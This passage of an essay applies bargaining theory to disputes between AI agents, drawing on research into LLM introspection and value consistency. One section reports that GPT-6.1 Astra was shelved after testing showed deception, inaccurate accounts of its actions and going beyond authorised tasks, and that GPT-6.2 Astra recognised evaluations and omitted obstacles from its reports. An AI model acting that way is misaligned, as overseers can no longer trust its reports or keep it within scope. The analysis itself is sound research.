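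A model's general principles may also differ from its choices in a particular case. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the two. In one example, it asked a model whether sacrificing one life to save five was morally acceptable, then asked the model to imagine controlling a trolley heading towards five people. Wang and colleagues object that the second question was also hypothetical, so neither answer shows what a model would do if it thought the choice was real. The same objection applies to asking an agent whether it would go to court.

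Wang and colleagues also cite Huang and others (2026), who found that different models state almost identical values but often don't behave as they say. Because nearly every model describes itself the same way, these descriptions can't help agent 2 tell a resolved agent from an unresolved one. Agent 2 might learn more by testing its own model, since models tend to have similar preferences. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two models' preferences over types of question typically had a correlation of 0.79, but this fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 for professional assignments, which are closer to the work an agent does in a dispute.

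### Preferences that change with the question

Wang and colleagues found that several of the 20 models strongly tended to choose an option because of its position in the list. They randomized the order of the options and removed the effect statistically, which is reasonable for finding the underlying preference, but the agent in a real dispute still has the bias.

Suppose agent 1 would settle 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2) if the order of its options made no difference, but listing an option first multiplies the odds of choosing it by four. Agent 1 then settles 86% of the time when settling is listed first and 27% when it is listed second. A report that agent 1 "prefers to settle" would be correct as a summary but would mislead a rival about the half of its decisions in which settling is listed second.

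Other critics question whether the underlying preference exists. A test that makes a model pick one of two answers produces a ranking even if the model is indifferent. To see how much this matters, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model compared the values in the abstract and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. In some versions, the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

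When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the match between their stated and revealed rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. When the models could decline to pick a side in the comparisons but not in the dilemmas, the correlation rose, to about 0.7 for the same model. When they could decline in both, it dropped to around zero or below for many models.

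Models gave one of the neutral answers in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some gave almost no other answers. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models have weak, indeterminate or context-sensitive preferences, and that forced choices hide this. The near-zero correlation is not strong evidence on its own, because the rankings excluded neutral answers, which left some models with few choices to rank. Neutral answers could also result from training that discourages models from taking sides on moral questions.

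An agent facing an expiring offer can't answer "Depends", so its forced choice in a concrete case is what matters to a rival. The most useful result is therefore that the priorities a model stated when it was free to decline matched its later choices better than those it gave when the test required an answer. If this holds for disputes, agent 2 should let agent 1 say "it depends" and give more weight to the answers agent 1 does commit to.

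Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated values by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably help, and the Claude models' choices matched their stated values less well afterwards. Agent 1 therefore can't count on reminding itself of its stated values to make its choices match them.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested preferences over everyday tasks, which a model might rank easily, while Mahajan and colleagues tested priorities among conflicting values. But Wang and colleagues also note a study by Yamin and others (2026) that tested revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence. A decision to keep paying for a lawsuit probably resembles a conflict of values more than a choice between sorting words and writing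 metaphors.

### Whether a model knows itself better than outsiders do

A model could still be the best judge of its own disposition if it could learn about that disposition in a way others cannot. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can feel but others must infer from behaviour.

Binder and others (2024) trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions about the first model. The first model's predictions were more accurate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that the first model could use information not available from its behaviour alone.

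*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a rival explanation, that models predict similar models better and each model is most similar to itself. On this view, agent 1 has no special knowledge of its own resolve, and agent 2 could predict that resolve about as well by running the same model.

Models also did poorly on a test of a simpler kind of self-knowledge. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write sentences at low and high temperatures, then asked both those models and others to judge which setting had produced them. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model's report followed the style of the text instead of the actual setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predicted their own temperature no better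 than they predicted other models' temperatures.

Temperature affects how much an agent's decisions vary from one run to the next, so a model that can't detect its own temperature can't reliably report whether its decision to sue is firm or close to a coin toss.

Models have done better at reporting preferences that researchers had trained into them. In one experiment reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models were trained to make choices according to random weights, then asked to state those weights in a separate conversation. They could not infer the weights from their earlier answers or from common sense. Untrained models' guesses were nearly uncorrelated with the true weights (0.10 and −0.01), but the trained models' reports were accurate enough to count as evidence of privileged access.

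This result is the most relevant to bargaining, since the weight an agent puts on legal fees relative to computing time sets its relative cost. Betley and others (2025) found something similar for attitudes to risk. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the models Betley's team trained to make risk-seeking decisions could describe this tendency when asked.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the possibility that training also stored a description of the preference, which the model retrieved without observing its own decision process. This wouldn't matter to Agent 2 as long as the description was correct. But if the description and the disposition are separate, an owner could train one without the other and produce an agent that sincerely believes it is resolved but gives up after the first bill. These experiments also covered simple preferences that researchers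 had chosen, whereas many of the preferences Wang and colleagues found were unintended.

Models can also be unreliable about why they made a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models generally explained biased answers with plausible reasons that left out the bias. When researchers planted hints in a question, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of cases. People make the same mistake, and the survey cites 1977 experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. If agent 1 refused a settlement because it was listed second, agent 1 might explain the refusal as a matter of principle, and agent 2 would then expect agent 1 to refuse the next offer too.

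Researchers have also tested access to internal states more directly, by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* calls the original experiment a demonstration of privileged access, but finds that the ability doesn't depend on which concept the researchers insert. A general sense that something had changed would tell agent 1 little about how long it would fight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from the evidence that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

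A developer can sometimes see a preference that the model can't report. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's, because a researcher can read how strongly the model leans towards one answer over another. If agent 1 gave "accept" a probability of 80% and "sue" 20%, its developer could see this from a single question. But the choices studied this way are one-word answers given without deliberation, and an agent that reasons at length before deciding might choose differently.

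### What OpenAI learned by testing GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI learned about one model's dispositions only by testing it. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own testing. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

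By contrast, OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra also improved on its predecessors in one respect that looks a lot like resolve. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The company planned to investigate the cause of the regression, so even the developer did not yet know why the model behaved this way.

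In a dispute, a rival would probably take such persistence for high resolve. If the agent also went beyond its instructions, it might keep fighting after its owner would have settled, and the owner's honest account of its own limits would then mislead the rival. The inaccurate reports are harder to interpret, because the published accounts of the tests do not show whether the model had poor self-knowledge or dishonestly concealed what it knew it had done.

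Testing has limits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises do not measure how it behaves the rest of the time.

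### What an agent can honestly tell a rival

Agent 1 can honestly report facts that don't depend on self-knowledge, such as its instructions, its budget for legal fees and whether its owner has to approve a lawsuit. It can also report how often copies of it sued in tests that resembled the dispute. But a statement like "I would sue over anything less than 0.45" is a forecast, and it deserves only as much trust as the accuracy of agent 1's past forecasts about itself justifies.

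A rival can believe that agent 1 is sincere and still act as if the statement were false. Suppose agent 2 makes a final offer, and half of all agents in agent 1's position would sue over an offer of 0.25. As before, the low offer is the better bet for agent 2 unless the chance of a lawsuit exceeds two thirds. Agent 1 now says that it would sue, and agent 2 knows that it means it. If agents that would sue predict this 80% of the time, and agents that would settle wrongly predict it 50% of the time, the chance that agent 1 would really sue is

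0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%

so agent 2 makes the low offer anyway, and 62% of such disputes end in court. If agents that would settle made this mistake only 30% of the time, the chance would be 73%, and agent 2 would offer 0.45 and avoid the lawsuit. Better self-knowledge would have kept the peace here, with no change in anyone's honesty.

Agent 1 can also hurt itself by admitting that its answer depends on the wording. The agent in the earlier table sued over "40% of the pool" 10% of the time, but over the same offer worded as "10 points less than an even split" 95% of the time. If agent 2 learns this, it will offer 40% in the first wording and keep 0.59 on average, more than the 0.55 it would get from a safe offer of 0.45. The agent's owner would do better to have it restate every offer in one standard form before deciding, which would also give it a single disposition to report.

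A deadline can have the same effect as a change of wording. In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint as a deadline approached. Before then, the model could have given a sincere and well-supported account of its own caution that later proved wrong.

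## When neither side knows: shared ignorance and conflicting beliefs

An agent that doesn't know its own strength can still avoid a contest if its rival is equally ignorant, because the bargaining model doesn't require either side to know the odds.

Suppose agent 1's chance of winning a lawsuit is 0.7 or 0.3, depending on how the judge reads one clause of a contract. Both readings are equally likely, and neither agent knows which one the judge will choose. A lawsuit costs each side 0.05 of the pool. Both agents expect agent 1 to win half the time, so they accept any split that gives agent 1 between 0.45 and 0.55 of the pool. The range would be the same if they knew that agent 1's chance was 0.5, since its width is the sum of the costs.

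An agent that dislikes gambling has no reason to mind the extra uncertainty either, because its chance of ending up with the whole pool is 0.5 in both cases, but it does dislike going to court. If its satisfaction is the square root of its share, court gives it a satisfaction of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, the same as a guaranteed share of about 0.20. Two such agents would accept any split between 0.20 and 0.80. An agent that instead always plans for the less favourable reading expects only 0.25 from court, so two agents of this kind would accept any split from 0.25 to 0.75.

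What matters is whether the two agents know the same things.

| Who knows how the judge will read the clause | Least agent 1 will accept | Least agent 2 will accept | Likely settlement for agent 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Both, and agent 1's case is strong | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Both, and agent 1's case is weak | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Only agent 1, and its case is strong | 0.65 | 0.45 | None |

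No procedure can guarantee peace in the case shown in the last row. Agent 1 gets 0.5 on average in the first row and in the next two taken together, so sharing the answer neither helps nor harms it overall.

Each agent must also be confident that the other is ignorant. In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet study when agents who start from the same beliefs can all know, and know that the others know, that their estimates of an event match. Except for events that everyone can see, this is possible only if they all know that none of them can tell whether the event occurred. If agent 2 suspects that agent 1 has looked up the answer, they no longer share their ignorance in this sense.

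### Testing in private and testing together

Agent 1 has a reason to find out how strong its case is. Suppose the agents are about to split the pool evenly, and agent 1 secretly runs a mock trial that shows how the judge will rule. If its case is strong, it goes to court and expects 0.65. If its case is weak, it accepts the even split and gets 0.5. Agent 1 now averages 0.575 instead of 0.5, while agent 2's average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Together they lose 0.05 on average, because half of these disputes now end in court.

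Agent 2 may still sign if it thinks a secret test is unlikely. An agent 1 that had secretly tested its case and found it strong would have refused, so agent 1's willingness to sign is slight evidence that its case is weak. If the chance of a secret test is 40%, an agent 1 that signs has a weak case with probability 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Agent 2 then expects 0.5 from court, the same as from the settlement. If it thinks a test is more likely than 40%, it refuses the even split.

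Private testing could be a serious problem for AI agents. A firm can run thousands of simulated trials overnight on its own servers and would have trouble proving to a rival that it had not. The possibility of a private test can spoil an equal split even if nobody runs one.

A joint test doesn't have this effect. Suppose both agents watch a mock trial before a panel that finds for agent 1 80% of the time if its case is strong and 5% of the time if it is weak. If the panel finds for agent 1, both agents put agent 1's chance of winning in court at 0.68. Otherwise, both put it at 0.37. Either way they share one estimate, so the range is still 0.10 wide and they can settle near the new estimate.

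Two agents that are equally uncertain gain nothing from a joint test. If they dislike risk, they would rather have half the pool for certain than an even chance of getting 0.7 or 0.3 of it. A joint test is mainly useful to an agent that expects its rival to test in private. For example, agent 2 would average 0.5 after a conclusive joint test, but 0.375 if it agreed to an even split and agent 1 tested secretly.

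### Deals signed before either side knows

The agents could also settle while both are ignorant. If they agree to an even split today and agent 1 later finds that its case is strong, it would gain 0.15 by breaking the deal and suing. Requiring each agent to post a deposit of at least 0.15, forfeited if it breaks the deal, would remove that gain.

Without a deposit, agent 2 may also want to leave the deal. If agent 1 keeps its promise after it has had time to learn the answer, agent 2 can infer that agent 1's case is probably weak, and would then expect 0.65 from court. A deposit that binds agent 1 also prevents this inference, since agent 1 would keep the deal whatever it had learned.

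Fey and Ramsay stress that no one can hold a state to such a deal. But a court would enforce a contract between two firms under one legal system, so their agents could settle before the firms upgrade to new models next month, while neither side knows which new model will be the better litigator.

If both agents will eventually see the answer, they can sign a deal that doesn't need enforcing. The deal would give agent 1 a 0.7 share of the pool if a court reads the same clause in agent 1's favor in another case, and a 0.3 share otherwise. Each agent then gets 0.05 more than it could expect from going to court, whatever the answer is.

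### When the unknown fact is a cost

Now suppose that both agents know the odds are even, but neither knows whether agent 1's cost for the lawsuit would be 0.05 or 0.25. The two are equally likely, so agent 1 expects a cost of 0.15 and a payoff of 0.35 from the lawsuit. Agent 2's cost is 0.05, so the bargaining range is 0.35 to 0.55.

An even split works here no matter who learns the cost, as it did when agent 1 knew its cost from the start. It also needs no deposit if the agents agree on it in advance. A deal that gave agent 1 only 0.40 would need a deposit of 0.05, because agent 1 would otherwise prefer to sue if it later discovered its cost was low.

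Private testing can still lead to a contest if agent 2 makes a final offer. If neither agent knows agent 1's cost, agent 2 offers 0.35 and agent 1 accepts. If agent 1 has privately learned its cost, agent 2 does best to risk offering 0.25, as before, and agent 1 goes to court half the time. Agent 1 averages 0.35 with or without the test, but agent 2's average falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

This also makes unstable values less dangerous. An agent whose willingness to sue varies with the wording of an offer has no single cost of suing to discover, but half the pool satisfies it as long as its cost never falls below zero.

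Errors about costs are also less harmful than errors about the odds of winning. Even if both agents wrongly think a lawsuit costs nothing, the range of settlements they would both accept only shrinks to a single point, as it did for agents whose instructions left out the legal fees.

### Estimates that add up to too much

Write e1 for agent 1's estimate of its own chance of winning and e2 for agent 2's estimate of its own. Agent 1 wants at least e1 − c1, and agent 2 wants at least e2 − c2. No settlement can satisfy both if these demands add up to more than the whole pool:

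(e1 − c1) + (e2 − c2) > 1

or, with the costs moved to the other side,

e1 + e2 > 1 + c1 + c2

Two agents are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, but this rules out a settlement only when the excess is larger than the total cost of fighting. Suppose fighting would cost each agent 0.1 of the pool. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, each needs at least 0.55 of the pool, so no split satisfies both. If each puts it at 0.58, each needs at least 0.48, and any split that gives each agent between 0.48 and 0.52 satisfies both.

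The two agents' claims can add up to more than the pool even when one of them expects to lose. If agent 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and agent 2 puts its own at 0.35, together they want 1.05 times the pool.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this idea famous in *The Causes of War*. He argued that war usually follows a crisis that the parties can't resolve because they "have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". His explanation leaves open whether those estimates conflict because of private information, different starting beliefs or faulty reasoning.

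### Can private information make both sides optimistic?

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argued that private information alone can't support Blainey's explanation. They illustrate this with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They play only if both agree to. The higher roll wins 1, the lower loses 1, a tie pays nothing, and each player pays a small fee to play.

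1. If Alice considers only her own roll, she plays when it is 4 or more, because she is then more likely to win than to lose. Bob does the same.
2. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can't win with a 4, so she needs at least a 5. Bob reasons the same way.
3. If Bob plays only with a 5 or 6, Alice can't win with a 5 either.
4. Both now play only with a 6, which guarantees a tie and a wasted fee. So neither ever plays.

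In *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, Serena (2019) studies players who draw no inference from what their rivals do. Serena compares them to bidders who overpay at auction because they forget that they win only when everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Fey and Ramsay generalised the example. They assumed that both sides share a common prior, that war happens only if both choose it, and that either can instead have a peaceful settlement whose terms don't depend on how the two behaved in the crisis. If war breaks out, both sides know they are in one of the situations where both would choose to fight. Each side is willing to fight only if its chance of winning, averaged over those situations, is at least its average settlement plus its cost of fighting (c1 or c2). The two sides' chances add up to 1, and so do their settlements, so adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥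 1 + c1 + c2. This is impossible when fighting is costly, so rational sides never fight under these assumptions. The result survives some departures from rationality, such as leaders who ignore bad news.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) replied that the assumptions rule out war for reasons unrelated to optimism. In their example, both sides know everything. War is worth a quarter of the prize to each, and the available settlement gives one side four fifths and the other one fifth. The second side would rather fight but can't, because the first can impose the settlement. In a longer 2010 draft, they argue that if war requires both sides to agree, peace must too.

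They also objected to the comparison with a bet. Someone who wants to bet reveals confidence, so the other side can learn from it. In a crisis, a weak side has an incentive to bluff, so the reasoning that stops Alice and Bob from playing never begins.

Slantchev and Tarar use the standard model, in which an uninformed side makes a final offer to a side that knows its own strength. War happens only when the uninformed side is confident enough to make a low offer and the informed side is strong enough to refuse it. Fey and Ramsay had argued that such a war is not due to mutual optimism, because the uninformed side learns of its mistake from the refusal, just before the fighting starts. Slantchev and Tarar answer with an example in which the informed side's chance of winning may be a quarter, a half or three quarters. A refusal then rules out only the lowest chance, and the uninformed side can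 remain hopeful enough to make another offer that is too low.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) object to how Slantchev and Tarar define optimism. The computing pool supports their objection. In the example where only agent 1 knows its strength, agent 2 makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance of a strong rival is below 0.8. If it puts that chance at 0.78, it expects to win only 39% of the time, while a strong agent 1 expects to win 70%. These estimates add up to 1.09, below the 1.10 that would rule out a deal. Agent 2 still makes the low offer, and Slantchev and Tarar would call it optimistic, but it is optimistic only about its offer being accepted.

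If agent 2 thinks there is a one-half chance that its rival is strong, the estimates add up to 1.20, and no settlement would satisfy both agents if agent 1 is strong. Conflicting estimates can therefore stop rational agents from settling, as Blainey thought, but many of the fights in the standard model would happen even without them.

### When one side can start the fight

Much of this dispute is about whether a contest requires both sides' consent. Fey and Ramsay later dropped that requirement. Their examples, which also appear in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019), involve two states that each get half the prize if neither attacks.

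In the first example, each state is one of three equally likely types. Type A can attack with a new weapon such as poison gas, type B can defend against it, and type C can do neither. A beats C 90% of the time, B beats A 70% of the time, and all other fights are even. Suppose war costs each side 0.05. Considering only its own type, a state of type A or B expects to win 57% of the time, so it would rather fight than take half. A state of type C expects to win 37% of the time, so it prefers peace.

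In equilibrium, only type A states attack. A type B state reasons that its decision matters only if the other side is not attacking. The other side must then be type B or C, and type B has no advantage over either. So two type B states stay at peace even though both were optimistic at first, while a type A state attacks a type C state that never wanted to fight.

Giving one state full information can then start a war. Suppose state 1 secretly learns state 2's type. If state 1 is type A, it no longer attacks a type B rival, because it knows it would probably lose. So when state 1 holds back, a type B state 2 can no longer rule out that it faces type A, the only type it usually beats. The uninformed state 2 therefore attacks whenever it is type B. If both are type B, they go to war, although state 1 knew that peace was better for it. This is another way private testing can do harm.

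In their second example, types A and B are equally strong, and each beats type C 65% of the time. With war costs of 0.10, every type expects less than 0.5 from fighting. Peace is one equilibrium. In another, types A and B always attack, because each expects that only type C rivals won't attack, and fighting those is worth 0.55. Peace then holds only when both states are type C, so eight of the nine pairings end in war, even though no type would have chosen war on its own estimate.

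Lawsuits, sabotage and price wars belong to this second setting, since one agent can start any of them alone. Fey and Ramsay prove, for a broad class of such models, that optimism on one side is enough to create a risk of a contest. Their 2007 theorem applies better to contests that both agents must join. If agent 2 proposed a coding competition to decide who gets the servers, agent 1 would have good reason to ask why agent 2 wanted it.

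### Agreeing to disagree

The reasoning behind the dice game goes back to Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the fact, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

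Suppose both agents start out thinking there is a 50% chance that agent 1 has the stronger case. Each privately consults an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and each adviser says that its own client's case is stronger. Each agent now thinks there is an 80% chance that it has the stronger case. If they honestly exchange these figures, each can work out what the other's adviser said without being told. The two opinions are equally reliable and contradict each other, so both agents return to 50%. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on Econlib, write that knowing someone's opinion gives a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

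Bargaining agents have little reason to exchange honest estimates, since an agent with discouraging advice would also claim an 80% chance of winning. The estimates therefore never become common knowledge, and Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply. But the theorem does imply that if two agents have openly compared honest estimates and still disagree, their priors differ or at least one of them is reasoning badly. Slantchev and Tarar therefore go a little too far when they conclude that it has no bearing on mutual optimism.

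The theorem does not apply to differing priors, because they are not information that the agents could share. Suppose each agent starts out 80% sure that its own case is stronger. They then show each other both advisers' reports, which cancel out. Neither agent has any private information left, but each is still 80% sure that it has the stronger case.

Fey and Ramsay discuss a 2004 model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam in which two sides have different priors, which can lead to war. Fey and Ramsay prove that any model with differing priors and perfect reasoning has an equivalent in which the sides share a prior but process information badly. They prefer the second description because differing priors alone don't explain where the disagreement came from.

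An investigator might be able to trace why AI agents hold conflicting beliefs. Two language models may disagree because their developers trained them on different data, or because one firm's instructions describe its agent as the best negotiator in the market. Researchers have measured overconfidence in language models, and it could have the same effect on bargaining whether one calls it a prior or a reasoning error.

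### Errors that similar models share

Agents built on similar models will probably make some of the same mistakes. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted which software tasks they would complete. Their predictions mostly agreed and were mostly wrong.

The effect of a shared mistake in a dispute depends on what the mistake is about. The table shows several shared mistakes about a lawsuit that is actually even and costs each side 0.05.

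| Mistake that both agents make | Agent 1's estimate of its own chance | Agent 2's estimate of its own chance | Shares for agent 1 that both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Both think the law favours agent 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Each overrates itself | 0.58 | 0.58 | None |
| Each underrates itself | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Both think a lawsuit costs only 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

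If both agents misread the law in the same way, they still settle, though agent 2 gets less than it should. Settlement can fail when each agent overrates itself. Two copies of one model can have exactly the same bias and still reach opposite conclusions, because each believes that it is the better litigator.

Serena cites experiments in which too many people entered competitions on easy tasks, apparently forgetting that the tasks were easy for everyone else too. An agent that finds it easy to write a good legal brief could likewise overlook that a rival running on the same model also finds it easy.

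Similarity could also help the agents correct the error. If agent 1 knows that its rival is a copy with the same evidence, and the copy also claims a 58% chance, agent 1 should realise that at least one of them is wrong, see no special reason to think it is the copy, and return to 50%. It is unclear whether current models would reason this way in a real negotiation. The correction fails if the copies have different instructions or private evidence, since agent 1 might then have a good reason to trust its own figure.

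### What fighting teaches

When two sides disagree about the odds, fighting gives both of them evidence. Fey and Ramsay describe a line of work, going back to Donald Wittman in 1979, in which wars continue until the two sides' estimates are close enough for a settlement. They list Smith and Stam's paper and a 2004 paper by Robert Powell among its successors. In these models a war is a series of battles, with chances to settle along the way.

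Suppose the two agents are sabotaging each other's systems. Agent 1 wins each skirmish 70% of the time if it is the stronger and 30% of the time if it is the weaker, and it would have the same chance of winning a decisive fight. A decisive fight would also do each side damage worth 5% of what is at stake. Each agent starts out 80% sure that it is the stronger. They can settle once their estimates of their own chances of winning a decisive fight add up to no more than 110%.

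| Agent 1's lead in skirmishes | Agent 1's estimate of its own chance | Agent 2's estimate of its own chance | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 124% |
| 1 | 66% | 55% | 121% |
| 2 | 68% | 47% | 115% |
| 3 | 69% | 40% | 109% |

Once agent 1 is three skirmishes ahead, both would accept a split that gives it about 0.65 of the pool. If agent 2 gets three ahead, both would accept the reverse split. One of them reaches that lead after about six skirmishes on average. If each agent loses 0.005 of the pool per skirmish, they lose about 0.06 between them, compared with 0.10 in a decisive fight.

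Joint tests could teach them the same thing without the damage, provided that both agree the tests resemble the real contest. Unlike agents that share their ignorance, agents with conflicting beliefs should both welcome such a test, because each expects to be proved right. After a perfect test, each agent here would expect to get 0.62 of the pool, compared with 0.57 from a decisive fight.

Learning by fighting works only if the first battle doesn't end the war and both sides revise their estimates properly. The second condition is doubtful for language models, which kept overrating themselves in the contract experiment even after seeing their failures.

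Fighting also reveals resolve, but more slowly. In the earlier price war, agent 1 planned to hold out for eight months, and agent 2 would last either four months or twelve. If agent 2 is still selling after the fourth month, agent 1 knows it faces the more resolved version and can quit, having lost 8% of the market's value instead of 16%. Agent 1 could not have learned this in the first month, because both versions of agent 2 would have behaved the same way.

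Uncertainty about strength and resolve can also make both sides hopeful when one is much stronger. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) models a strong country and a weak one that can bargain again if the weak one survives the first round of fighting. The strong country makes a harsh offer because it hopes the weak one will collapse. The weak country refuses because it hopes to survive and then find its opponent unwilling to fight a long war. Debs applies the model to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945.

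An AI agent with far better sabotage tools than its rival could end up in the same position. It might expect one attack to end the dispute, while the rival expects to restore its systems from backups and wait for the attacker's owner to stop paying. The first attack would show whether the backups worked, but the rival would learn how long the owner would keep paying only by holding out.
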